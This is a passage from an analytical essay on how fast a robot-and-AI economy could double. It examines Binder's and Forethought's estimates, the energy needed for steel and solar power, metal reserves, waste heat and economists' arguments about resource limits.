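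Using cheaper equipment that wears out sooner would also speed up growth. If the economy doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years will be a tiny part of the capital stock for nearly all of its life, so companies have little reason to pay for the extra durability. Finally, companies could use more robot labour and less other equipment, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of the wages they replace. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41 a year, which doubles the economy in about six months.

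Older American production methods offer another way to estimate the gain. The von Neumann rate of the US economy, with labour treated as free, has more than halved since 1947 because companies have replaced workers with equipment. With robots doing the work, some old methods would be cheaper again. Binder used a computer to choose the best method for each of 97 comparable products from the tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Combined with the first three changes, this gives a rate of 1.69 to 1.84 a year.

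These estimates deserve less confidence than the 0.59. An AI model supplied the limits on how far each kind of equipment could become cheaper, and no measurements support them. The estimates of how easily companies can switch between equipment and labour come from small changes in wages, but Binder applies them to a fall of over 90%. He also didn't recalculate the cost of depletion. Equipment that wears out sooner would need more metal for replacements, and recyclers might not recover all of it.

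One reader of the series proposed making the machines smaller, because many industrial processes run faster at smaller scales. The reader's crude calculation gave a doubling time of about five weeks for an economy at a fifth of normal size. That economy would later build full-sized machines. Ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way, so an economy that relies on both would probably take much longer to double.

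### Forethought's estimate of about a year

In May 2025, a year before Binder published his series, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought estimated the doubling time in two simpler ways. Their first method divides the value of factories by what they produce:

time to reproduce the capital = value of the capital / value added per year

American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and they estimate a year or less. (Both amounts are misprinted as "bn" in the research note, and the ratio is inverted.)

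The two-year figure is a payback time, not a doubling time. If factories reinvested their output continuously, they would double in 1.4 years, ignoring wear, even without better management. But the calculation leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. It also counts all value added as new capital, although roughly half of it pays for labour, and robots would still cost something, even if less than people. These errors push in opposite directions, so the method gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

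Davidson and Hadshar's second method starts from a single robot. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, so a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work. If it cost $100,000, it would repay that in five months. They then lengthen the estimate because a fast-growing industry has to build new factories rather than use existing ones. If companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, doubling within one year makes the factory's share of the robot's cost ten times as large. Rushing construction also adds to the cost. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human planning and design lowers it to about one. They put less weight on this method, and elsewhere in the note they give the initial doubling time as "a few years".

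Agreement with Binder's result is weaker support than it would be if the calculations were fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the first method, and Arnscheidt also did early work on the project behind Binder's series. The first method and Binder's calculation also both use American capital statistics. The second method is more independent, but its answer depends heavily on rough corrections.

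Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. From past cost trends in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose each of the first three doublings takes a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings then take three years in total, the next three take a year and a half, and the three after that take nine months. If this pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some physical limit has to stop it earlier. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the shortest possible doubling time is days or weeks, based on how fast fruit flies and rats multiply.

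How many times the robot population could double depends on how many robots the Earth can hold. Davidson and Hadshar treat energy as the limit and estimate 100 trillion humanoids. At 80 kg each, those robots would weigh 8 trillion tonnes, about 30 times as much as all the iron in identified ore. Davidson and Hadshar reply to such objections that the human body is made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen, so robots could be too. That may be possible eventually, but those robots would be very different from the ones whose one-year doubling time Davidson and Hadshar start from.

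### Work and permission the model leaves out

Binder's rate requires robots and AI to do every job in the production chain. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary study of American growth, Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue that "weak links" would restrain an AI boom. When production needs many tasks, the slowest can limit output, however cheap the others become.

Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. This is correct if the last task takes a twentieth of working time and most people can learn it. But a 20-fold increase is a little over four doublings, so an economy growing at 0.59 a year would reach that limit in about five years. Binder expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then. If the last task were setting up the machines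 that make chips, for example, few of the freed workers could do it, and the shortage would come much sooner.

A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, thought Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. This seems right, because the calculation gives the fastest growth an economy could achieve with certain methods, and governments and owners may choose to grow much more slowly.

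Binder expects regulation to delay growth rather than prevent it, since factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them. This is more plausible for factories than for mines, because nobody can move an ore deposit. If Australia, Brazil and Russia, which hold most of the iron in the world's reserves, limited new mines, the rest of the world would exhaust its own reserves after about three and a half doublings of iron output instead of five.

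## Energy for making steel and running robots

If 10 billion robots weighed 80 kg each and consisted only of steel, they would contain 800 million tonnes of steel. Making a tonne of steel takes about 20 gigajoules (GJ), so the steel for the whole fleet would take a one-time 16 exajoules (EJ), or 16 billion GJ. Running the robots would take far more energy. Todd puts the power use of Tesla's Optimus at 0.3 kilowatts. Ten billion of them working without pause would draw 3 terawatts (TW), or 95 EJ a year.

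World electricity demand in 2025 was 31,779 terawatt-hours, or 114 EJ, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). Making the steel for the robots would take as much energy as the world's power stations deliver in seven weeks, although most of that energy would come from coal rather than electricity. Running the robots would take electricity equal to 83% of 2025 demand every year. In two months of work, each robot would use as much energy as it took to make its steel.

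Both estimates could be too low. A real robot contains about 21 kg of aluminium, according to Nikolic's figures. *World Best Practice Energy Intensity Values for Selected Industrial Sectors* (Worrell, Price and colleagues, 2007) gives 70.6 GJ per tonne for the most efficient aluminium production. Making the robot's aluminium would take about 1.5 GJ, nearly as much as making 80 kg of steel.

Todd's figure of 0.3 kW per robot is consistent with Optimus's 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery, which would last about eight hours at that rate. But Binder assumes 1 kW, which may be more accurate for robots that lift and dig. He also assumes that a server drawing 12 kW can control about 30 robots, which adds 0.4 kW per robot. At 1.4 kW each, 10 billion robots would need 14 TW, nearly four times the world's current electricity supply.

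Solar power is growing fast enough to make the lower figure plausible. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that solar output rose by 636 terawatt-hours in 2025, to 2,778 terawatt-hours, and that it has doubled about every three years. One year's growth could power about 240 million robots drawing 0.3 kW each. If the trend continued, solar plants would add enough power for 10 billion robots in about ten years, or for the 14 TW in about sixteen. Other users would compete for that power, since total electricity demand grew by 849 terawatt-hours in 2025. But robot owners could easily outbid them, because an hour of robot work would use 3 cents of electricity at Todd's price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

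### Why steel needs so much energy

Most of the energy in steelmaking goes into separating iron from oxygen. In *Theoretical Minimum Energies To Produce Steel for Selected Conditions*, Fruehan, Fortini and colleagues (2000) calculated that turning pure iron oxide into liquid steel takes at least 8.6 GJ per tonne. Melting pure scrap takes 1.3 GJ, so the separation accounts for about 7.3 GJ. No invention can lower that amount, because iron gives off the same energy when it combines with oxygen again.

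Binder uses a slightly lower minimum of 6.6 GJ per tonne. An ideal process that made solid iron at room temperature wouldn't have to melt the iron, and could draw some of its energy as heat from the surroundings. Making the 800 million tonnes of steel for 10 billion robots would take at least 5 to 7 EJ.

The table compares the minimum energy use with that of real plants, in GJ per tonne. The best-practice figures come from Worrell and colleagues, and the averages come from worldsteel.

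| | From ore, in a blast furnace | From scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| Best practice, energy used at the plant | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| Best practice, including fuel burned in power stations | 16.3 | 6.0 |
| World average, 2024 | 23.9 | 9.8 |

The best plants use less than twice the minimum energy needed to start from ore. Part of the excess is hard to avoid in a blast furnace. The iron dissolves about 5% carbon, which raises the minimum for a tonne of pig iron to 9.8 GJ, and melting the waste rock and coal ash raises it to 10.4 GJ. Baking coal into coke and fine ore into lumps takes another 2.7 GJ at the best plants, although Fruehan and colleagues note that neither step is theoretically necessary.

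The gap between the average plant and the best is smaller than it appears in the table. The best-practice figures are for mills that cast steel directly into thin slabs, which saves most of the energy for rolling. For mills with ordinary rolling and finishing, Worrell and colleagues give a best-practice figure of 20.6 GJ, including fuel for power stations. The average blast-furnace plant uses 16% more than that. Use Less Group's *Steel Efficiency Analysis* gives a similar gap of a little over 10%.

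Steelmakers have already made most of the easy energy savings. Average energy use fell from about 50 GJ per tonne in the 1960s to 21 GJ in 2024, according to worldsteel's *Energy use in steelmaking*, but it has hardly changed since 2022. Using less steel could now save more energy than making steel more efficiently. The Use Less Group estimates that factories cut off a quarter of all steel before it reaches a product, and that most products contain a third more steel than they need because a heavier design is cheaper to make. Cheap robot labour could make lighter designs worthwhile.

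### Carbon dioxide, hydrogen and electrolysis

Steelmaking releases an average of 1.92 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The average is 2.34 tonnes with blast furnaces, 1.47 with direct reduction and 0.69 with scrap, according to worldsteel. In a blast furnace, the reaction that removes oxygen from the ore produces about 1.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of iron, even if no heat is wasted.

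Making 10 billion robots from blast-furnace steel would release 1.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about half of what the steel industry emits in a year. Steel for the wider economy would release far more, about 200 billion tonnes if all the iron in today's ore reserves were made into steel this way. IRENA estimates that steel's direct emissions of 2.8 billion tonnes in 2023 were about 7% of the world total from energy and industry, so 200 billion tonnes is about five years of that total.

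Hydrogen can replace the coal. It combines with the oxygen in the ore and leaves water:

Fe₂O₃ + 3H₂ → 2Fe + 3H₂O

IRENA estimates that making steel with hydrogen cuts emissions by about 95% if the hydrogen is made with renewable power. A Swedish plant, HYBRIT, delivered the first batch of such steel in 2021. Each tonne of iron takes 54 kg of hydrogen, and splitting water takes roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of hydrogen. Including the electric furnace, the process uses about 3,300 kilowatt-hours per tonne of steel. Making all of the world's new iron this way would take about 4,700 terawatt-hours a year, which is 15% of current electricity demand and 1.7 times what solar plants now produce.

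IRENA considers the method close to commercial maturity and counts planned projects that would produce about 80 million tonnes a year, or 4% of world steel output. The obstacles are limited supplies of rich ore, cheap renewable power and hydrogen, and a price 40–70% above that of ordinary steel. The extra cost would matter little to a robot maker, since it adds less than 1% to the cost of a car.

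Electrolysis uses an electric current instead of hydrogen to separate the iron and oxygen in ore. IRENA says the method is still at an early stage and names Boston Metal and Electra as companies working on it.

Neither method has yet changed the industry's averages. Emissions per tonne of steel were the same in 2022, 2023 and 2024, and emissions from direct reduction rose from 1.36 to 1.47 tonnes, which suggests that plants still rely on natural gas and coal. The companies that reported to worldsteel, which make about half the world's steel, got less than 2% of their energy from renewable sources in 2024. Oxygen furnaces, which mostly use iron from blast furnaces, still made more than two thirds of all steel in 2025.

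### Energy payback and the limit on growth

A power system's energy payback time is the time it needs to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day. It pays back in ten days. Even if every panel's whole output went into making more panels, the number of panels could grow by only a tenth each day, which doubles it in about a week. In general,

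highest growth rate = 1 / payback time

An economy that runs on these panels can't keep growing faster than they do, however cheap everything else becomes.

In June 2026 Binder published a fourth part of his series, which applies this idea to every industry. An industry's payback time is how long it takes to make enough of its own product to duplicate its plants, including what its suppliers use. He calculated these times from the American input-output tables, both for today's energy supply and for an economy run on electricity from ordinary solar plants.

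| Industry | Payback with today's energy | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.11 years | 0.01 years |
| Electricity | 0.08 years | 1.57 years |
| Machine tools | 0.08 years | 0.08 years |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 years | 0.05 years |
| Computing | 0.03 years | 0.03 years |

Steel mills could produce the steel for a second set of mills in about 18 days, so steel is far from the limit. Solar plants would take 19 months to generate the electricity needed to build a second set of solar plants, because they need much more equipment than gas plants for the same output and because builders in this economy use electricity for work that fuel does now.

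The change lowers the whole economy's maximum growth rate from 1.15 to 0.48 a year and lengthens the doubling time from 7 to 17 months. The 1.15 figure is well above Binder's main estimate of 0.59 because it leaves out offices and other things that only human workers need, and apparently also construction delays and costlier mining. With those delays, a solar economy would take more than 17 months to double.

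Energy limits growth the most in these figures, but machine tools, steel and other equipment limit it almost as much. Even if energy were free, those limits would let the rate rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5.

### How far oil, gas and coal would go

Fossil fuels would allow faster growth for a while. Binder estimates how long by asking how much fuel went into today's buildings and machines.

Oil companies had extracted 1,572 billion barrels by the end of 2024, and he estimates that about 500 billion of those went into building the present capital stock. Building a second stock of the same size would take another 500 billion. Cars, aircraft and chemical plants would use more during the construction, bringing the total to 700 to 1,000 billion. About 1,500 billion barrels remain, so oil could support one doubling, though the last barrels would come from expensive sources such as oil sands and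 the Arctic. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels.

Binder also writes that growing the economy fourfold would largely exhaust the remaining oil. That fits his other figures only if nearly all of it went into construction, since building three more copies of the capital stock would take 1,500 billion barrels.

Natural gas would last longer, since a fivefold economy would need about 300 trillion cubic metres and a tenfold one about 675 trillion, out of the 790 trillion that remain. Coal is more plentiful still, with over 10,000 billion tonnes recoverable. The present capital stock took about 130 billion tonnes to build, so the nine more copies needed for a tenfold economy would take nearly 1,200 billion. Burning that much would release over 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or about 50 years of emissions at the present rate.

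One reader objected that companies can already turn coal and gas into liquid fuel, so a shortage of oil needn't stop growth. Binder agreed there are plenty of substitutes and said his limit applies only to today's methods. The objection seems right, but making oil from coal would add to emissions. The climate is therefore a stronger reason to stop using fossil fuels than the amount left in the ground, at least for the first few doublings.

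### A solar plant that lasts one year

Ordinary solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, because most of their weight is glass and metal that protect them for 25 years. A fast-growing economy has little use for panels that last that long, so Binder designed a system that uses as little material as possible and lasts one year. He chose solar power because wind and hydropower can't grow enough and nuclear plants take too long to build.

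The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which a machine rolls out on the ground and fastens with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as a glass panel. Two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly, replace the silicon used in ordinary panels. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

The payback time follows from three numbers. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The panel turns 25% of the light into electricity, and dust, heat and wiring take a fifth of that, which leaves

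200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Making a square metre of panel takes 4.1 MJ, which the panel generates in a little over a day. With nearby cables and converters included, the system takes 1.7 days to generate the energy used to make it.

Robots and factories also need power at night and far from the panels. For storage, Binder uses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let the iron rust as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, but the ore costs almost nothing. Aluminium cables on steel towers carry the power to its users.

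| Distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Storage shortens the energy payback time over long distances because the line can carry a steady current instead of the noon peak. For a 1,000 km line, the cables, towers and converters take more than three times as much energy to make as the panels. If making every material took only the theoretical minimum energy, the payback time would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days.

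These times leave out the energy that goes into the factories. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and in a year it turns out metal that takes 62 million MJ to make, so it has to run for 16 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy in the cell. The faster the system grows, the newer its factories are, and the more of their cost falls on each new panel. Binder adds this up in a formula:

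payback time = 10.4 + 154 × g

Here g is the growth rate per day, and 154 combines the energy in 36 kinds of factory. Growth can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so the highest rate is 0.054 a day, which doubles the system in 13 days. Delays in building the factories and processing the materials raise the doubling time to 16 days. When Binder used the amount of equipment in today's factories instead of his own lighter designs, the doubling time before delays was 32 days.

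The result depends on several things that nobody has yet done at scale:

- Perovskite panels of this kind would have to reach 25% efficiency and survive a year outdoors. The record in the laboratory is 28%, and Binder expects 22–25% for finished panels, so he uses the top of his own range.
- One of the catalysts in the batteries would have to last a year, but tests have shown only hundreds of hours. A simpler catalyst would lower the efficiency to about 50%.
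- Robots would have to supply plenty of labour, and factories would have to pass materials on with almost no waiting. Even with twelve days of delay at every step, though, the system would double within about a month.
- The factories would have to be as light as an AI model estimated when Binder asked it to design them. Most would be up to six times lighter than comparable plants today, and the trucks would have to run around the clock.

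The catalyst and the factories seem the smaller risks, because Binder calculated that the system would still grow quickly without them. He didn't do the same for the panels. If they lasted only three months, a fleet in constant use would use about 11% of its output to replace itself, which is tolerable. If they had to weigh ten times as much to survive wind and hail, making them would take about ten times the energy, and the payback time at 1,000 km would rise from 10 to about 26 days, still much less than a year.

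This design would remove energy as the main limit, but it wouldn't make the whole economy double in weeks. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips may hold growth back more, because their supply chains are longer and harder to analyse from basic physics.

### Materials for a very large solar fleet

Binder also calculated how much material the system would need at different sizes. The world now uses about 18 TW of energy in all forms. The largest size, 6 petawatts (PW, or 6,000 TW), is what the panels would produce if they covered all land on Earth. The table gives amounts in millions of tonnes. The last column is reserves divided by the amount needed per terawatt.

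| Material | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Reserves are enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 70 TW |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | 60 TW |

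Running 10 billion robots on solar power at 0.3 kW each would take about 80 million tonnes of iron and 2.7 million tonnes of copper, both small compared with a year's mining. Allowing for losses in storage and transmission, the solar panels would cover roughly 110,000 square kilometres, about the area of Bulgaria.

Caesium and iodine, which go into the perovskite, would run short first. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, though extracting it would cost more, and Binder expects that other perovskites could work without caesium. Tin and nickel reserves would run out at around 500 TW. Identified iron resources would be enough even for 6 PW, though the panels and power lines would take more than 60% of them.

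The 1,500 million tonnes of copper resources that Binder lists would run out at 1,700 TW, when panels covered a little over a quarter of the land. He writes that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the land, but that is true only if miners could extract nearly all the copper that geologists think exists, including undiscovered deposits.

Recycling matters more when panels and cables have short lives. A 1 PW fleet would contain 884 million tonnes of copper, and its owners would have to replace all of it every year. If recyclers lost a tenth of it, miners would have to supply 88 million tonnes a year, nearly four times what they produce now. Once a fleet that large stopped growing, its owners would surely switch to panels and cables that last longer.

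### Sunlight and waste heat

The land area of the Earth is 149 million square kilometres, so at 40 watts per square metre the most that panels on land could produce is

149 × 10¹² m² × 40 W/m² ≈ 6 × 10¹⁵ W = 6 PW

This is about 330 times present energy use, or a little over eight doublings. The real limit is lower, since much of the land gets less sun, and people and wildlife need some of the land. Panels on a tenth of the land would allow about five doublings. Floating panels could add more.

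Fusion or nuclear plants could produce more power without covering the land, but nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose more heat only by getting warmer. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the surface by about 3°C. That is roughly 0.8°C for each extra watt per square metre. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, so

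warming in °C ≈ 0.8 × power in watts / (5.1 × 10¹⁴)

| Heat released | Per square metre | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| 18 TW | 0.035 W | 0.03°C |
| 100 TW | 0.2 W | 0.2°C |
| 1 PW | 2.0 W | 1.6°C |
| 6 PW | 12 W | about 9°C |

A limit of 1°C would allow about 640 TW, which is 35 times present energy use, or only five doublings. The last row is less certain because the relationship may not stay proportional for such large changes.

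Solar panels add less heat where the ground is dark, because dark ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. If panels reflect 10% of the light and the ground reflects 15%, each square metre of panel adds 10 watts of heat while generating 40 watts of electricity. Pale desert sand reflects about 35%, so panels there would add 50 watts, more heat than a fusion plant would release to generate the same electricity. Painting other surfaces white could offset some of the added heat. Because the oceans warm slowly, an economy that doubled every year could pass the limit decades before the full warming arrived.

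If each robot used 0.3 kW, 640 TW would run about 2 trillion robots, provided nothing else used energy. The 100 trillion humanoids that Davidson and Hadshar consider possible would need 30 PW, five times what solar panels covering all the Earth's land could supply. If that power came from fusion, it would add 59 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, about a quarter of the sunlight the Earth now absorbs.

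## Whether rising material prices would stop the growth

Robots that can do every job would make labour plentiful, but they would not add any land or ore. One reader of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* thought this made its estimates of doubling times pointless. The reader argued that automated factories would still need energy and raw materials. If labour were almost free, everyone who owned robots would bid for the same ore, land and power, and prices would soar. Extra robots would then have little to work with, and growth would stall. The reader added that cheap labour and costly land were normal in Europe for most of the last thousand years.

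The reader also cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. For example, if labour is 60% of the cost of making something, free labour can cut the total cost by at most a factor of 2.5 if the other costs stay the same.

Tom Davidson replied that his estimate already includes the cost of materials, because the value that equipment produces can come from mining as well as manufacturing. He agreed that materials would get more expensive as the best deposits ran out. But he expected new deposits and substitutes to make up for this, as they have before, and asked why anyone should assume otherwise.

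Davidson's first point is weaker than it sounds, because his figures left out mines. Binder's figures included them, and poorer ore lengthened each doubling by only a few days. Davidson's second point depends on how quickly miners could move on to poorer deposits. The reader doubted only that they could do it within a year or two.

### A fixed input in a formula

Economists often use this formula for an economy with two inputs:

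Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·R^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is the number of machines (including robots), and R is the yearly supply of materials. All three start at 1, and a is the machines' share of costs at the start. The number r measures how easily machines can replace materials, for instance by cutting parts more precisely and wasting less metal.

Suppose R never grows. If r is below 0, K^r shrinks towards zero as machines multiply, and output can never exceed (1 − a)^(1/r) times R. If r is between 0 and 1, K^r keeps growing and output has no ceiling. As r approaches 0, the formula turns into

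Y = K^a·R^(1−a)

In this middle case output has no ceiling either, but each doubling of machines less than doubles it, so growth gradually slows.

In the table, a is 0.9, so materials start as a tenth of all costs. The Yale economist Nordhaus (1992) used the same share for natural resources in *Lethal Model 2*, a review of the debate on limits to growth.

| Machines | Output if hard to substitute (r = −1) | Middle case (r = 0) | Output if easy to substitute (r = 0.5) |
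|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 7.9 times | 8.7 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 63 times | 83 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 501 times | 816 times |
| Unlimited | 10 times | unlimited | unlimited |

When r is −1, a tenfold increase in machines makes materials 28 times as expensive, and they make up more than half of all costs. In the middle case, their price rises about eightfold, but they remain a tenth of all costs.

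Suppose the number of machines at first grows at Binder's rate of 0.59 a year, and the economy always reinvests the same share of its output. Once there are 100 times as many machines, their number doubles every 1.9 years in the middle case and every 1.4 years when substitution is easy. When r is −1, doubling would take 13 years even if no machines wore out. If a tenth of them wore out each year, their number would level off at about 60 times the starting number.

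The objection is therefore correct if R is fixed and r is well below 0. If r is closer to 0, output still has a ceiling, but it can be so high that it hardly matters. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites estimates of how easily American companies replace labour with capital, which correspond to values of r from about −1.2 to −0.15. If materials were equally hard to replace, the ceiling could be from 7 times to 5 million times the starting output. The value for materials could lie outside this range, since replacing steel is a different problem from replacing workers.

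### Whether the supply of materials is fixed

The machines in K include excavators, crushers and furnaces, so R doesn't have to stay fixed. If mines and mills grow as fast as everything else, doubling K also doubles R, and output doubles whatever the value of r.

In an example from Erdil and Besiroglu that uses tasks instead of materials, AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, people still have to do the other 10%, and r is −1. If workers and equipment couldn't move between tasks, output would rise at most tenfold. Because they can move, the remaining tasks get ten times as many workers and machines, and output can rise 100-fold. Robots that can work in mines could raise the supply of materials in the same way.

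Opening new mines takes time, though. If the number of machines doubled every year for three years before any new mine opened, and r was −1, materials would become 22 times as expensive. The price would fall again once the mines caught up. Sprecher and Kleijn (2021) similarly argue in *Tackling material constraints on the exponential growth of the energy transition* that suppliers of materials may not be able to keep up with exponential growth in renewable energy.

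The amount of ore in the ground is fixed, but recyclers can recover most of the metal in old machines. Ore therefore limits the number of machines that can exist at one time more than it limits their yearly output. Identified ore contains enough iron to support about eight times the present stock of steel, or three doublings. After that, growth would depend on mining poorer rock, using other materials, or getting more output from each tonne.

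### What past prices show

Copper is a good test because its ore is now only a quarter as rich as in 1900. Mines produced about half a million tonnes that year and 23 million in 2025, yet the price of a tonne, in today's money, fell from roughly $14,000 to $10,000. The price was even lower in 2002, at roughly $3,000, but it more than tripled after that, when China's demand grew faster than mines could expand, and it has not returned to its old level.

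Worries about shortages have followed these swings. *Metal scarcity* describes how, over the last century, periods of concern alternated with periods when resources were abundant and cheap.

The best-known test of such worries is a bet from 1980. The biologist Paul Ehrlich expected population growth to make metals more expensive, and the economist Julian Simon expected them to get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. After ten years, the loser would pay the change in the metals' total value, adjusted for inflation. By 1990 the world had over 800 million more people, but the metals had lost more than half their value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

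The result depended heavily on the starting date, because metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of shortages and inflation. Economists later checked every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won the bet in about 60% of them. The bet is therefore poor evidence for either side, and the longer record for copper is more useful.

Nordhaus also looked at productivity, and reported that output per hour of work rose 4.3% a year in American iron mining and 6% in copper mining between 1973 and 1989, compared with 0.7% for businesses outside farming. In oil and gas it fell 3.5% a year. Some of the gains in metal mining probably came from giving each miner bigger machines. That would help a robot economy much less, because it would have plenty of labour but be short of machines.

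Davidson and his co-author Rose Hadshar rely on the broader claim that a shortage of resources has never capped economic growth. Another reader objected that for most of history, populations were close to the largest their land could feed. The claim fits the last two centuries much better than the rest of history, but the world economy took decades to double in those centuries.

### How fast technology would have to improve

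Nordhaus was responding to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for the Club of Rome, and its 1992 sequel. Both used computer models in which growth usually ended in collapse. He showed that a few assumptions were enough to produce this result. The models assumed no continuing technological progress and that plentiful inputs couldn't replace scarce ones, as when r is below 0. If an economy can't do without a resource that is running out, its output eventually shrinks as fast as its use of the resource.

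He then worked out the middle case. Land and natural resources each account for a tenth of costs, population grows 1% a year, and the use of resources falls 0.5% a year. To keep income per person from falling, technology has to improve by at least

0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

Technology in rich countries had been improving by 1–2% a year, so scarcity was easy to overcome. Nordhaus didn't think this settled the question, which he considered empirical. He noted that prices can signal a shortage but can't prevent it.

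His small number depends on slow growth. If the robot economy grew at 0.59 a year and the supply of both land and resources was fixed, technology would have to improve by 0.2 × 0.59, or about 12% a year, to keep growth from slowing. If the supply of resources grew as fast as the economy and only land was fixed, technology would have to improve by 6% a year. Both rates are well above the historical rate of technological improvement.

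AI might speed up research enough to reach them. Without any progress, growth would slow but not stop. If land and resources were both fixed, a tenfold increase in machines would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 1.9.

### Shulman's answer to the economists

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made an earlier version of the "weak links" argument. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, essential tasks that are hard to improve can keep growth slow even after almost all tasks are automated. Economists call this a Baumol effect. As most goods become cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on the few that don't. Ore and land could slow growth in the same way as a task that nobody can automate.

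In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, the independent researcher Carl Shulman argued that such effects have not stopped growth before. Farming once made up most of the economy. As machines made food cheap, spending moved to other things, but people still became many times richer. Shulman pointed out that if something that can't grow goes from 1% of the economy to 99%, everything else must have grown enormously in the meantime.

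This reply works best for things people buy for their own sake. His example is a society that cares only about time with the original *Mona Lisa*, which no robot could supply. Steel is different because it goes into the machines that make everything else, so a shortage could hold back other industries before they had grown much.

Shulman expects more energy and better mining technology to make poorer ores usable, which he says is why predicted peaks in oil and mineral production have caused so little trouble. He accepts much of the reader's argument about prices, agreeing that natural resources would eventually stop the growth and expecting old equipment to lose value relative to them. But he thinks the limit is very far away.

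Shulman supports this mainly with figures for energy. If people harvested 5–10% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, each person would have about a million watts. But even 5% is about 10 petawatts, and the waste heat could warm the planet by several degrees. Shulman regards heat as a serious limit. He gives no comparable figure for metals, which might run short earlier. Three doublings of the steel stock would be a lot of growth by today's standards, but they would take only three years if the stock grew with an economy that doubled every year.

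Erdil and Besiroglu complain that most people who expect physical limits to stop growth never calculate how much growth those limits would allow. They think it about as likely as not that widespread automation will lead to growth of more than 30% a year by the end of the century, but they list land, energy and capital among their reasons for not being more confident.

Forethought takes a firmer view in its introduction to the interview with Binder, writing that scarcity of raw materials is not "a hard barrier". Binder's results support this for the first few doublings, but an economy 100 times as large would need more metal than anyone has identified, unless it used much less metal per unit of output.

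### Land, permits and environmental damage

Mining would take up little of the world's land. Digging up all 900 billion tonnes of identified iron ore from pits 100 metres deep would take about 3,300 square kilometres. Copper for an economy ten times as large would take about 11,000 square kilometres more, if the ore averaged 0.25% copper. The two areas together are about the size of Montenegro. Even if waste heaps, ponds and roads took ten times as much land as the pits, mining would cover only about 0.1% of all land, far less than solar panels would need.

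The problem is where the mines would be, because ore is often under forests, farms or the homes of Indigenous people. A mine can also pollute a river far beyond its site. Nordhaus called this kind of obstacle a "political limit". A society may be able to prevent the damage at a modest cost but lack the will or skill to do it.

He also described a "scale limit", when an economy produces more waste than nature can remove. For a pollutant that builds up over time,

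highest lasting output = removal rate × dangerous level / emissions per unit of output

In Nordhaus's example, a catastrophe would occur if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. If companies couldn't reduce emissions per unit of output, the world economy could grow to only about a quarter above its 1992 size before that happened. Nordhaus said that nobody had shown these assumptions to be realistic. Solar power and making steel with hydrogen would reduce the emissions. Mine waste may be harder to manage. Natural processes remove heavy metals from it very slowly, so mine owners have to contain it for a very long time, and the amount of waste grows as the ore gets poorer.

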